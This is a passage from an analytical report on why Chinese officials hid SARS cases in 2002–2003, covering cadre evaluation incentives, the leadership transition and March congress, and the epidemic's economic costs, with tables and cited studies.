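Secrecy rules probably did more harm by keeping technical information from doctors in other provinces than by restricting newspapers, which propaganda officials could silence anyway. The doctors needed that information to protect themselves and their patients. The rules are still a poor excuse for the Chinese CDC, which did not send its prevention advice to hospitals nationwide until April, long after the disease had become public.

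## Why local officials hid cases from their superiors

Secrecy law barred officials from telling the public about an outbreak, but it gave them no right to hide one from their superiors. Some hid cases anyway. The usual explanation is cadre evaluation, the system by which superiors score officials against targets and decide whether to promote or punish them. According to the American think tank FPRI (2024), most scholars who see any consensus about Chinese politics would agree that this system best explains how local officials behave. The sources describe this motive well, but it is much harder to show that it led particular officials to hide SARS patients.

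### Who scored whom

Each party committee appoints, promotes and dismisses the leading officials one level below it, so counties judge township officials and provinces judge city officials. Edin's *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (2003) describes how this worked in townships, drawing on seven months of fieldwork between 1996 and 1999 and about 150 interviews in 12 counties in Jiangsu, Shandong and Zhejiang. All 12 counties were prosperous and coastal, so her findings may not hold for poorer regions.

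Township heads and party secretaries signed performance contracts with the county that made them personally responsible for meeting targets. "Soft" targets counted for little, and The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024) describes them as non-binding and hard to measure. "Hard" targets were numerical and mostly economic. One Shandong township had to reach an output of 700 million yuan and a profit of 54 million. A leader who missed a "veto" target lost credit for all his other work that year.

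Family planning and social order were veto targets nationwide. In one Zhejiang county, embezzlement of more than 200,000 yuan, violence that killed someone, or a demonstration by more than 50 people counted as a serious breach of social order. Counties could add their own vetoes, and one made cremation a veto target to save land. Zhao (2016), in an article on the website of a Chinese government think tank, counted 20 townships and villages with a veto on family planning, 18 with one on public order and four with one on government revenue.

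Disease control is not among the veto targets that Edin and Zhao describe. An epidemic would probably have done little direct damage to a leader's score, while a crowd outside a hospital could have cancelled out a year's work. The Diplomat calls economic growth the most significant hard target, and in many cases a veto target. In a doctoral dissertation on prefectural leaders in Zhejiang and Hubei, Mei found that promotion criteria heavily favoured growth.

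It is less certain how much these scores affected careers. One county rated 59 of its 357 officials excellent, 292 competent and only two incompetent. Its ranking of leaders put more pressure on them than these ratings did, because the county praised the top 15% and disgraced the bottom 5% at its annual meeting. Edin acknowledged that a statistical study was still needed to establish the link between high scores and promotion. Political connections also mattered, and Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, set out to measure how much performance and connections each counted.

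Most of this evidence comes from townships and prefectures. The officials who mattered most during SARS ran Guangdong and Beijing, where ties to top politicians probably counted for more. The ranking of targets is also a better guide to 2003 than to recent years. Wang (2018) argues in *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era* that the ranking no longer describes how superiors judge officials.

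Scholars disagree about why local officials depart from central policy. Susan Whiting's chapter *The Cadre Evaluation System at the Grass Roots* (2009) treats them as agents who act against their superiors' interests and know things their superiors do not. Edin thinks central control had grown stronger, and that local leaders neglected some policies mainly because the centre ranked others higher. Edin's argument fits the general neglect of public health before April 2003, since officials were following the centre's priorities. It does not explain why officials reported false figures, which made sense only if their superiors could not see the true ones.

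### Who could check their reports

In testimony in May 2003, the political scientist Yanzhong Huang argued that Chinese officials answer only to their superiors, because their superiors appoint them, and that this creates "perverse incentives" (Congressional-Executive Commission on China, *Dangerous Secrets*, 2003). Officials feared that any mishap in their area could keep them from being promoted, so they distorted what they reported. Voters could not remove them, newspapers could not investigate them freely, and judges answered to the same party committees.

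Some people in China made the same complaint that April. A Shanghai newspaper editorial, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Media Hail China's War on SARS*, criticised government departments for being accountable only to their superiors. Yu Guoming, a public opinion researcher in Beijing, said officials more often got into trouble for speaking than for keeping quiet.

Superiors did get some information from below. Village leaders and managers of local firms rated township leaders anonymously each year, and citizens could send letters of complaint to higher levels. One study that Edin cites found that such letters supplied 80% of the clues about official misconduct. But villagers who could spot a corrupt official could not recognise a new virus, and secrecy rules restrained the doctors who might have recognised it. Local leaders also had reason to discourage letters. In one Shandong county,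 problems with letters counted as a breach of social order, which was a veto target.

Huang also argued that false good news helps the leaders who receive it, because the party's claim to rule rests on economic and social progress. This is harder to test, but if he is right, those leaders may not have looked very hard for the truth.

Gail Henderson, a medical sociologist who spoke at the same hearing, objected to the phrase "Dangerous Secrets" in its title. She said that few governments, rich or poor, had promptly admitted the spread of HIV, and she warned against using public health problems as shorthand for political criticism. Huang accepted that officials elsewhere distort reports too, but argued that citizens' groups in democracies can check up on them. Henderson is right about the motive, since officials anywhere may stay silent to avoid blame. But as Huang's reply suggests, officials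 in China were less likely to be caught, because fewer outsiders could find out.

### When hiding cases pays

In a simple model, an official compares the harm he would suffer from reporting an outbreak with the harm he risks by hiding it. Reporting does him harm *c*, through blame, a lower ranking and perhaps a lost promotion. If he hides the outbreak and his superiors find out, he suffers harm *L*. If *p* is the chance that they find out, hiding does him harm *p* × *L* on average, so he hides the cases when *p* is below *c*/*L*. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

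| What superiors punish | *c* | *L* | He hides cases if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mildly | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Concealment harshly, outbreaks mildly | 2 | 30 | 7% |
| Outbreaks harshly, concealment mildly | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Both harshly | 6 | 30 | 20% |

Officials become more honest when superiors raise only the penalty for concealment, and less honest when superiors raise only the penalty for having cases. If superiors triple both penalties, the threshold stays at 20% and officials are as ready to hide cases as before.

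The rule may also explain why officials who start hiding cases find it hard to stop. Suppose an official thinks a small cluster will probably die out, puts the chance of exposure at 10% and keeps quiet. Three weeks later the disease has spread, and the chance is 50%. But reporting it now means admitting to three weeks of silence, so *c* may have risen from 2 to 8. With *L* still at 10, his threshold would have risen from 20% to 80%, and he would still do better by saying nothing. Superiors who want to hear bad news would have to be lenient with people who report late.

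Neither *c* nor *L* includes the harm to patients in other provinces or countries. An official who thinks only of his career will therefore hide an outbreak even when reporting it would save many lives and hurt his career only slightly. Many people don't think only of their careers. The doctor in Guangzhou who reported a patient from Heyuan did so although no law required it.

### How bad news gets lost on the way up

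News of an outbreak normally passed through several offices, and officials in each could have the same motive to stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four levels and officials at each pass on bad news 70% of the time. Leaders at the top would then hear of only 24% of outbreaks (0.7⁴), even though officials at each level usually report honestly. They would hear of 66% if each level passed on bad news 90% of the time, and 6% if each did so half the time.

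This calculation assumes that each level decides independently. In practice, city officials who know that the province does not want bad news are less likely to report it, so even fewer reports get through. But an epidemic produces many reports. If ten clusters each lead to a separate report, the chance that at least one reaches the leaders is about 94%, though on average they would learn of only two or three clusters. They would probably know about the disease but badly underestimate the size of the outbreak.

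### The responsibility pledges of spring 2003

After central leaders made SARS a priority in April 2003, local officials had to take personal responsibility for cases in their areas through "responsibility pledges" (*junling zhuang*, originally a soldier's vow to accept punishment if he failed). The pledges resembled the performance contracts that Edin had described, but disease could now end an official's career too. An official in a poor county could do everything right and still have cases, and the Institute of Medicine chapter criticises the pledges for ignoring local conditions such as the quality of the health system.

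Under the rule above, a pledge raises *c*, the cost of admitting to cases. Beijing also raised *L*, the penalty for being caught hiding them, by warning officials against cover-ups and punishing many of them. If both rose in proportion, officials would have been no more honest than before. But Beijing made exposure more likely too, by sending inspection teams to 26 provinces to search records for unreported cases. For example, an official who hides cases only when the chance of exposure is below 20% would start reporting them if inspections raised it from 15% to 40%. The inspections therefore probably did more for honest reporting than the pledges did.

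The pledges also gave officials a stronger reason to prevent cases. Officials across the country sealed off villages and checked travellers' temperatures. Until 2 June, Shanghai quarantined people from badly affected places such as Beijing for 10 days, even if they had no symptoms. Huang thinks officials found it safer to be overzealous than to look "soft". A pledge could therefore reduce both the number of real cases and the share that officials reported, and the official totals alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

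Huang writes that manipulation of SARS data remained a serious problem after 17 April 2003, and that when higher-level leaders demanded fewer cases, the statistics afterwards showed fewer. This claim is hard to interpret because he gives no figures or dates and cites only one source, from 2003. The epidemic began to lose momentum in late May, so some of these demands may have come just before a genuine decline, or may have helped to cause one. The timing of the drops would help to show whether the data were manipulated. People can fall ill up to about ten days after infection, so a sharp drop within a day or two of an order would be suspicious, while a gradual fall over several weeks would not.

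### Evidence from accident statistics

Stronger evidence that career penalties distort official counts comes from a programme that began in 2004, the year after SARS. It set each province "death ceilings" for different categories of accidental death, and exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings.

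If officials had counted honestly, about as many provinces would have ended up just above a ceiling as just below it, because nobody can control the exact number of fatal accidents. Fisman and Wang found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category, which they call "suggestive of manipulation". Officials may also have tried harder to prevent deaths as the total approached the limit, for instance by closing a dangerous mine for the rest of the year. But safety work alone is unlikely to have stopped deaths just short of the ceiling in every category, so some officials probably falsified their reports.

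Fisman and Wang also found that accidental deaths fell more in provinces that gave safety incentives to city officials too. They suggest that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other. Some of the decline was probably real, but if city officials were under the same pressure to falsify figures, some of it may not have been. The programme may have saved lives while making the statistics less accurate, as the SARS pledges may have done.

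This study is closer to the concealment of SARS than Edin's fieldwork is, in that it concerns reports from whole provinces. Deaths are also harder to hide than patients with a fever and a cough, so officials who could falsify accident deaths could probably have falsified SARS cases. But the study cannot show that they did, and researchers cannot look for a similar break in the SARS figures because there was no numerical limit on SARS cases before April 2003.

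### How well the explanation fits Guangdong and Beijing

Career incentives poorly explain much of what happened in Guangdong, where officials did report the disease to their superiors in January and mainly kept it from outsiders. One possible reason is that the provincial government that took office that month could blame its predecessors for an outbreak that had started in November, so admitting to it was less risky. This is speculation, and the province apparently still waited until 8 February to notify the central government.

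There is direct evidence from Beijing that superiors received wrong information. According to Huang, the city authorities hid the real situation from the party's central leadership until April. On 2 April, the State Council declared that SARS was under effective control, relying on a briefing from the Ministry of Health.

The evidence about motive in Beijing is weaker. Huang attributes the city's silence in March to fear of disturbing the National People's Congress. This motive differs from protecting an evaluation score, although disrupting the congress would probably have hurt an official's career. Huang names no official who hid patients to protect a promotion, and he supports his general argument about distorted reporting with earlier scholarship on Chinese politics. The career explanation for Beijing is therefore an inference from how the system usually worked.

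The growth and social-order targets of civilian officials cannot explain all the missing cases, because some were in military hospitals. The army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals, and those 16 withheld their SARS figures from the Ministry of Health until mid-April 2003.

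## The leadership transition and the March 2003 congress

Jiang Zemin handed the leadership of the party to Hu Jintao in November 2002. In March 2003 Hu became president and Wen Jiabao became premier, but Jiang remained chairman of the Central Military Commission, which oversaw the army's hospitals. The transition overlapped with most of the epidemic. It may have given officials a reason to hold back bad news until the new government was in place, and it made it less clear who could order the army to share its figures.

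### A handover in stages

China's leaders hold posts in both the party and the state, and in 2002 and 2003 the party and state posts changed hands four months apart. The 16th Party Congress, held on 8–14 November 2002 (Dumbaugh, 2003, *China's New Leadership Line-Up*), replaced Jiang with Hu as party leader. It ended two days before the first known SARS patient fell ill, so nobody could have hidden the disease to protect the congress.

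New state leaders could not take office until the National People's Congress met in March. Until then, Miller explains in *Hu Leadership Focuses on Compassionate Conservative Governance*, older leaders who had retired from their party posts served out their terms in government. Zhu Rongji was still premier when he delivered the government's work report to the congress on 5 March.

Li Lanqing, the vice-premier responsible for health, was leaving too. By the end of the congress, all four vice-premiers, 18 of 28 ministers and eight of the nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee were new, according to Miller's *The 10th National People's Congress and China's Leadership Transition*. The health minister, Zhang Wenkang, kept his job but now had to get the attention of new superiors, whatever he had told Li about SARS.

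| Date | Politics | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 8–14 November 2002 | Party congress; Hu replaces Jiang as party leader | The first known patient falls ill on 16 November |
| 20 January 2003 | A new government takes office in Guangdong | The ministry's experts reach Guangzhou |
| 11 February | Three weeks before the National People's Congress | Guangdong announces 305 cases |
| 23 February | Ten days before the congress | Guangdong's propaganda bureau stops press coverage |
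| 5 March | The congress opens | Beijing's outbreak begins |
| 15 March | Hu becomes president; Jiang keeps his military post | WHO's global alert is three days old |
| 18 March | The congress closes | Beijing's cases remain hidden |
| 2 April | Wen chairs the State Council's first meeting on SARS | WHO advises against travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong |
| 20 April | The health minister and Beijing's mayor lose their posts | Beijing's official count rises about ninefold |

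The congress closed on 18 March, according to Miller and a commentary from that week, The Japan Times' *Economy top priority for new leadership* (2003). Some accounts wrongly give 14 March, but Hu was elected on the 15th, as CCTV's *New Chinese leadership elected* (2003) confirms.

### Two centres of power

The party and the state each have a Central Military Commission, and the two normally have the same members. Jiang chaired both and Hu was a vice-chairman, so Jiang was Hu's superior in the army even though Jiang had left the party's Central Committee and Hu outranked him in the party. About 200 of the 2,900 delegates at the March congress voted against keeping Jiang as chairman of the state commission.

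Outside analysts had to judge the balance of power between Hu and Jiang from small signs. On 6 March, the *People's Daily* reported that the leaders had planted trees outside Beijing. The story and headline put Hu's name first, but Miller noticed that the order of the leaders in the photograph favoured Jiang.

The army's newspaper came closer to open criticism on 11 March, when it quoted two delegates as saying that one centre meant "loyalty" but two centres meant "problems". The pun works because the Chinese character for "loyalty" contains the character for "centre" once and the character for "problem" contains it twice. Mulvenon, in *Reduced Budgets, the "Two Centers," and Other Mysteries*, interprets the article as an attack on the divided leadership. He thought a crisis was what this arrangement was least equipped to handle. The complaint seems to have been common, because PBS (2004)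 relayed a *Washington Post* report that senior officers had complained of two party lines of command.

SARS tested this arrangement in Beijing's military hospitals. Mulvenon explains in *The Crucible of Tragedy* that civilian and military bodies could share information only at the highest level. At that level, the army answered to Jiang. The *Washington Post*'s John Pomfret reported that Wen told the Chinese CDC on 7 April that the army was not reporting its cases. According to another press account that Mulvenon cites, Hu used his position as vice-chairman to persuade the army to disclose them.

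If both accounts are right and Wen learned of the problem shortly before 7 April, the divided command may have delayed the army's figures by about two weeks. If he had known for longer, the delay may have been longer too. But the army was secretive and ran its own health system well before Jiang began to retire. It also gave up its figures long before the division ended. Miller records in *With Hu in Charge, Jiang's at Ease* that Hu did not replace Jiang as military chief until September 2004. One leader holding both posts could have ordered the army to hand over its figures sooner, but only if he wanted them.

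Most of this evidence is indirect. Analysts inferred the tension between Hu and Jiang from newspaper layouts, public appearances and unnamed sources, and nobody has produced an order from Jiang to hide SARS patients. Jiang said nothing in public about the disease until 26 April. Fewsmith, in *China's Response to SARS*, found this silence harder to explain than the army's secrecy.

### Keeping quiet for the congress

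The clearest evidence that officials had the congress in mind comes from Jiang Yanyong, the retired army surgeon who later exposed Beijing's false figures. He said that medical staff at the city's military hospitals attended a briefing on the dangers of SARS in early March, and that their superiors told them not to publicise what they had learned in case it interfered with the congress.

If he was right, army officials knew about the disease and chose to conceal it, not just delay reporting it. This is one man's account, given about a month later, but he had worked at one of the hospitals involved, and his patient numbers proved far closer to the truth than the ministry's. Huang's Institute of Medicine chapter attributes the same motive to the Beijing city authorities, but the evidence for that is weaker.

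The timing of Guangdong's press ban of 23 February also fits. In China Brief's *SARS Crisis*, Gordon Chang writes that the national propaganda authorities ordered a halt on 25 February because they wanted to control bad news before the congress. There may have been a provincial order followed by a national one, or one of the dates may be wrong. Chang, a harsh critic of the party who had written a book predicting its collapse, cites no document for the motive. Critical questions in some newspapers triggered the Guangdong ban, but Chang's explanation could still be right, since such criticism would have been especially unwelcome ten days before the congress.

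Chinese media still reported some bad news as the congress approached. When bombs exploded on university campuses in Beijing in late February, the media reported it immediately. On 4 March, the day before the congress opened, the state news agency Xinhua cited this reporting as an example of a new "open politics" and declared that people had "a right to know". Miller notes that SARS tested this right almost at once.

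The difference may be that crowds of students had heard the explosions, so officials would have gained little by staying silent. Beijing's first SARS patients were in hospitals, where officials could order staff to keep quiet. The congress gave officials a motive to hide bad news, but they could act on it only when hiding the news was possible.

### How much of the delay the calendar explains

Ninety days passed between 20 January, when the ministry's experts reached Guangzhou, and 20 April. Grouping those days by what officials were doing gives a rough idea of how much the congress can explain.

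| Period | Days | What officials did | Role of the congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January – 10 February | 21 | Guangdong told the public nothing | Weak: leaders may have been busy preparing |
| 10–23 February | 13 | Guangdong announced the disease and newspapers covered it | None |
| 23 February – 18 March | 23 | The press ban began, and Beijing hid its first cases | Strong |
| 18 March – 2 April | 15 | The new government took over and made partial admissions | Moderate: new leaders were settling in |
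| 2–20 April | 18 | The ministry and Beijing went on giving false figures | No direct role |

The 23 days with strong evidence are about a quarter of the total. Adding the two weeks when the new government was settling in raises the share to about two-fifths, and adding the silence of January and early February raises it to about two-thirds. That last figure is almost certainly too high, because the congress was still weeks away during the early silence, and secrecy rules, the New Year holiday and ignorance of how the disease spread explain most of it. Guangdong's press conferences on 11 February are also hard to reconcile with a general policy of silence until March.

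Huang thinks central leaders were probably too preoccupied with the congress to issue any explicit directive on SARS before 2 April, but he admits that outsiders do not know what happened in those weeks. Some evidence supports him. On 25 March, a week after the congress closed, the government acknowledged for the first time that SARS had spread beyond Guangdong. The next day, Guangdong released its first new case total in six weeks.

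Xinhua reported on 26 March that Wen had chaired a cabinet meeting on the structure and staffing of a new commission for state-owned companies. The cabinet did not meet about SARS for another week, so the new government was probably still busy organising itself.

The effect of the congress is hard to isolate because foreign pressure was growing at the same time. WHO issued its global alert halfway through the session, and its experts reached Beijing within about a week of the session's close. The cabinet held its first meeting on SARS on 2 April, the same day WHO issued its travel advisory for Hong Kong and Guangdong. It is unclear from the dates whether the new leaders would have acted in late March anyway.

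The false figures of April are the strongest evidence that the timing of the congress does not fully explain the concealment. On 3 April, after Hu and Wen had taken up their new posts and the delegates had gone home, the health minister told reporters that Beijing had only 12 cases. The lack of a proper reporting system cannot account for the whole delay either. According to an article by the China Media Project, which follows the Chinese press, Gao Qiang, who replaced Zhang at the ministry, had to check with each of Beijing's 175 hospitals to get a true count, which took a full week. If the new government had ordered such a count when the congress closed, it could have had an answer by about 26 March.

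The number of days may still understate the congress's effect in Beijing. Officials who start hiding cases find it hard to stop, so a decision made for a two-week meeting could have kept them silent long afterwards. Beijing's outbreak also began on the day the congress opened, so no earlier period shows how officials there would have acted without it. It is quite possible that the congress started the concealment in Beijing and that fear of punishment then sustained it.

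### Coal mines and political meetings

In *The impact of political cycle*, Nie, Jiang and Wang (2013) looked for the same kind of effect in a much larger set of events, coal mine accidents. Every Chinese province holds its own annual "two sessions", the local counterpart of the March meetings in Beijing. The researchers used monthly figures from 2000 to 2010 to test whether accidents followed this calendar, controlling for other effects of time, such as seasons when mines everywhere are quieter.

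Mine accidents and casualties fell significantly during the sessions. Nie and colleagues conclude that officials seem to have achieved this by limiting production rather than by making mines safer. They argue that local governments care most about stability during the sessions and about growth for the rest of the year.

A fall in reported accidents could mean that fewer happened or that officials hid more of them. The link to production suggests that at least part of the fall was real, because a mine that digs less coal usually kills fewer miners. The fall was also larger in provinces with stronger media exposure, where accidents are harder to hide, which suggests that hiding was not the main cause. Officials may still have hidden some accidents. Those in provinces with active media had more to lose from a disaster during the sessions, so they had more reason both to prevent accidents and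 to conceal them. Fisman and Wang's study of death ceilings shows that officials manipulated accident statistics when their careers depended on them.

The fall was larger where the vice-governor in charge of safety had a chance of another term, which suggests that the meetings mattered partly because they decided which officials kept their jobs. Guangdong's change of government in January 2003 may have had a similar effect on the handling of SARS. The order for a full investigation came at about the time the new government took office, so outgoing officials may have preferred to leave the problem to their successors. But the growing number of cases could explain the timing just as well.

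The comparison with coal mines is limited because officials could not pause an epidemic for a congress. A governor who wants to avoid accidents during a congress can order mines to dig less coal, which may save lives while the order lasts. Officials could isolate SARS patients and protect hospital staff, but those measures would have drawn attention to the disease, and the quickest way to lower the official case count was to leave cases out of the reports.

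## Economic fears and what the epidemic cost

Apart from the congress, two events in early 2003 gave officials in Guangdong reason to worry about bad news. Chinese New Year, when families travel and spend heavily, fell on 1 February, and Guangzhou's spring trade fair, the largest in the country, was due to open on 15 April. Many writers claim that economic worries helped to keep the officials quiet, but the evidence for this is much stronger for April than for the months before.

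### Evidence of an economic motive

Yanzhong Huang writes in the Institute of Medicine volume that Guangdong's government considered the effect on local economic development when deciding whether to publicise the outbreak. He relies on reporting by John Pomfret and by Laurie Garrett of *Newsday*, and adds that officials anywhere would have faced a similar dilemma.

Garrett emphasised politics at a panel in Washington that July, after six weeks of reporting in China. According to the transcript, the Brookings Institution's *China and SARS* (2003), her sources told her that people very high up in the party had decided to hush up the disease until after the congress. She also said that Chinese laboratories had begun to compete commercially, and that some refused to share samples because each hoped to patent a vaccine or a cure. Their refusal may have slowed research on the virus, but this financial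 motive does not explain why officials hid patients.

Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the same audience that officials kept secrets partly because they feared undermining economic growth. He said they also feared panic, punishment from above and foreign interference, and he thought officials in the south had not wanted to disrupt the New Year holiday. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hong Kong's Unhealthy Relationship With the Mainland*, the authorities ordered the news blackout to avoid social instability and "an exodus of investors". Both explanations are outsiders' interpretations.

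Time reports more specifically that Zhang Dejiang, Guangdong's party secretary, shut down coverage on the eve of the New Year holiday so that panic would not reduce spending on food and travel. But the remark it quotes from an anonymous source does not mention money. Zhang reportedly asked his deputy why they should let newspapers write about the matter if the papers were not going to cover it responsibly. That fits the ban of 23 February better than the New Year, because newspapers had printed very little about the disease in January. If Zhang said it, he was probably annoyed with the press, and the magazine may have added the link to holiday spending itself.

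The evidence about the trade fair is better. The provincial government hosted the fair jointly with the Ministry of Commerce, so the officials managing news of the disease also needed foreign buyers to come. A few days before the opening, they confirmed that it would go ahead. The Los Angeles Times' *South China Is Nonchalant About Illness* described the decision as part of an effort to make everything look normal. A Guangzhou shopkeeper told the paper that cancelling would make people think something was wrong.

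On 14 April, the state broadcaster reported that SARS "does not seem to be affecting interest" in the Guangzhou trade fair, which it said would be the largest ever (CCTV, *More foreign firms to attend Guangzhou trade fair*, 2003). But it was counting exhibitors, and buyers were staying away. The Star's *Firms decline to take part in fair* (2003) had reported 11 days earlier that only 14 of the 135 Malaysian firms that had signed up still planned to go. The fair opened with nearly empty halls, and sellers said business was down by more than 90%, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in *Beijing High Tech Robotic Expos Postponed*.

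*The Values of Export Promotion* (Bai, Ma and Makioka, 2022) points out that exhibitors had applied by 1 October 2002, before the first known patient fell ill. The number of exhibitors is therefore not evidence of how foreigners saw the epidemic.

Other Chinese organisers also pressed ahead with their shows. China Economic Review's *major shows are cancelled* says the authorities had "no doubt" encouraged them, a phrase that signals a guess.

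Premier Wen Jiabao made the most direct appeal on 6 April, when he said that China would "warmly welcome friends worldwide", whether they came for tourism or business, and that the government was fully capable of controlling the disease. Michigan Public's *My meeting with Jiang Yanyong*, by the *Time* reporter Susan Jakes, quotes the invitation. It shows that the government wanted visitors and trade, but not that Wen knew Beijing's figures were false. Pomfret reported that Wen raised the army's missing cases with the Chinese CDC the next day, so he may already have known the figures were false when he spoke, or he may have been repeating what the ministry had told him.

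No public document shows that any official kept quiet about the outbreak from January to March to protect trade. That motive is still plausible, and hard to separate from the political one, because the government considered economic growth essential to social stability.

### Forecasts and measured losses

Economists began lowering their forecasts in early April. Xie, an economist at Morgan Stanley, cut his forecast for China's growth in 2003 from 7% to 6.5% on 2 April, according to Ellis (2003). When the government cancelled the May Day holiday, he thought the cancellation could lower growth by up to another 0.4 percentage points.

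Jong-Wha Lee and Warwick McKibbin made the most elaborate estimate, which appears in the Institute of Medicine volume. They used a model of the world economy in which countries are linked through trade and investment, and fed it three assumptions about China and Hong Kong:

- Investors would demand an extra two percentage points of return for the added risk.
- Demand in exposed services such as travel and retail would fall by 15%.
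- Costs in those services would rise by 5%.

Lee and McKibbin applied these shocks for six months to model a one-off epidemic. In a second scenario, investors and consumers expected the disease to keep returning, and the shocks faded over ten years. The sizes of the shocks came from financial analysts, so the results show what would follow if the analysts were right.

According to China's official figures, output in the first quarter of 2003 was 9.9% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth since 1997. Growth fell to 6.7% in the second quarter and recovered to 9.1% in the third, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges*, a 2004 briefing for the US Congress. Without SARS, second-quarter growth might have been about 9.5%, halfway between the quarters on either side. The shortfall of 2.8 percentage points in one quarter equals about 0.7%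 of a full year's output.

In a retrospective study cited by Bai and colleagues, Keogh-Brown and Smith (2008) estimated the second-quarter loss at 3%, mainly from tourism and foreign investment. This must be relative to what China would otherwise have produced, since output was still higher than a year before.

| Estimate | Method | Loss to mainland China, as a share of 2003 output |
|---|---|---|
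| Xie, April to May 2003 | Cuts to a growth forecast | 0.5%, then up to 0.9% |
| Lee and McKibbin, one-off epidemic | Global economic model | 1.05% |
| Lee and McKibbin, recurring epidemics | The same model | 2.34% |
| Quarterly growth figures | Second quarter compared with its neighbours | About 0.7% |
| Keogh-Brown and Smith | Retrospective study | About 0.75% (3% of one quarter) |

Xie was roughly right about the damage, but his growth forecast was too low. The Economist Intelligence Unit later estimated that China's economy grew by 8.5% in 2003, faster than in 2002, because it had been much stronger before the epidemic than he assumed.

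Lee and McKibbin's one-off scenario overstated China's loss by about half and Hong Kong's by more. They estimated that Hong Kong would lose 2.63% of its output for the year. Keogh-Brown and Smith later put Hong Kong's loss at 4.75% of one quarter's output, or about 1.2% of a year's. Their figures may miss some losses outside the second quarter, but to close the gap, Hong Kong would have had to lose more in the other three quarters combined than in the second, which was the worst.

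### Losses from staying away

Most of this damage came from healthy people avoiding places where they might catch the disease, and very little came from the illness itself. The mainland's patients were a tiny share of almost 1.3 billion people, and most recovered fairly quickly. Lee and McKibbin put the worldwide loss from a one-off epidemic at close to $40 billion, or nearly $5 million per patient, far more than treating them or losing their work could have cost.

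Travel suffered most. According to the Congressional Research Service, Beijing had nearly 94% fewer tourists in May than a year earlier, and China Southern Airlines carried 83% fewer passengers. Garrett told the Washington panel that she had bought ticket number 100 at the Forbidden City at three in the afternoon, two days before May Day. Retail sales in Beijing fell by 9.6% in May, while national sales grew by 4.3%, the slowest rate in five years. Garrett reported record car sales, however, as families afraid of buses and subways bought their first car.

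People who moved away to escape the disease or the quarantines also lost money. The government estimated that 5.5 million migrant workers left the cities, and Chinese analysts expected migrants to lose $4.8 billion in earnings by the end of the year.

Even for the government, most of the cost came from lost business. The government pledged $725 million to fight SARS, but a tax official expected it to lose between $2.4 billion and $3.6 billion in revenue, and tax relief for the worst-hit industries would cost another $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion. Together, the tax losses were five to eight times the amount pledged to fight the disease.

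Factories mostly kept running. Robert Kapp, president of the US-China Business Council, told the panel that production had not been seriously affected and that foreign shoppers were still buying Chinese goods. He thought widespread outbreaks in the southern factories would have been catastrophic, but these did not happen. Some employers locked workers in, partly to stop them from fleeing. Garrett had said earlier that people who saw only minimal economic consequences were "out of their minds". She was right about tourism and Hong Kong, but Kapp's view fits the later figures for China as a whole.

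### Why the losses were short-lived

Fear of infection faded once the outbreak subsided. The growth figures compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so the 9.1% for the third quarter means that output had returned close to its earlier path. Much of the income that services lost was never recovered, because a hotel, for example, could not sell May's empty rooms in September. Sales of goods could be made up later, because foreign shops still needed stock.

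The Congressional Research Service says that the spring 2003 Guangzhou trade fair closed after four days with $3.3 billion in contracts. Bai and colleagues, who used the fair's yearbooks, report that it ran in two phases until 30 April, so the final total was probably higher. The autumn fair took a record $20.49 billion in orders, and its spokesman said that this made up for the spring slump (China Daily's *Guangzhou fair sets records* (2003)). That is doubtful, because the autumn total was only about $2.1 billion higher than the previous autumn's, and the spring shortfall was almost certainly much larger.

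Exporters had found other ways to sell. Kapp described how Wal-Mart moved its buying sessions from southern China and Hong Kong to Dallas, and suppliers flew there with their samples. China's exports rose by 32.9% in the first 11 months of 2003, compared with 22.3% in 2002, although Credit Suisse First Boston had predicted that SARS would cut exporters' orders by 10–15%. The South China Morning Post's *On the rebound* reported that by October, buyers were willing to pay extra to refill their stocks.

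Bai and colleagues measured what exhibitors lost by comparing toy exporters that attended the fair with exporters that did not, before and after the epidemic. They adjusted for conditions in each province, since factories in badly affected places might have struggled anyway. Toy makers that exhibited in spring 2003 exported to about 7% fewer countries than they otherwise would have, a loss of between one and two countries for a typical exhibitor selling to 24. The effect was larger for small firms and had disappeared by March 2004. Bai and colleagues found no clear effect on the total value of exports, presumably because existing customers kept ordering and the fair mattered mostly for meeting new ones.

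### Did silence save money?

Concealment allowed business to continue almost as usual until late March. Guangdong's foreign trade in the first quarter was 33% higher than a year earlier, but it is unclear how much trade an honest warning would have prevented. Trade boomed even after the province announced the outbreak in February, but officials had played down the danger, and a franker announcement would probably have frightened more buyers.

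Someone who thinks only about money can reasonably gamble on silence, much as an official may gamble on hiding cases to protect his career. If a prompt warning would cost 90% as much as a late exposure, waiting is cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure is above 90%. Officials who believed that the warning would do most of the damage therefore had a reason to wait. Hitoshi Oshitani, a WHO epidemiologist quoted by Time, said that health ministry officials still thought "the disease would be gone in a few weeks".

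The gamble did not look absurd for a while in Guangdong, where new cases fell quickly after early February. It failed because the virus had already left the province. Better information would probably have prevented some of Beijing's cases, and a smaller outbreak there would have meant fewer closures and less fear. None of these economic studies estimates how much smaller the outbreak would have been.

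The damage from the travel advisories is also hard to isolate, because some businesses stayed away before WHO advised it. Kapp cancelled a board meeting in Beijing on 28 March, five days before the first advisory. He said that in the early weeks "nothing could be known", not even whether people could catch the disease on an aeroplane, and that companies then relied on WHO to decide when they could go back. The advisories may therefore have done more to prolong the slump than to start it.

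| Gain or loss | Available figure | What nobody in these studies estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of undisturbed trade | First-quarter growth of 9.9% | How much an early warning would have reduced it |
| A larger epidemic | Total loss of about 0.7% to 1% of China's output | How much of it earlier openness would have prevented |
| Travel advisories | Falls in tourism and air travel | How much people's existing fear would have caused anyway |
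| Investors' lost trust | 0.33% of output in Lee and McKibbin's one-off scenario | How much came from secrecy and how much from the disease |
| The Chinese public's lost trust | None | Any of it |

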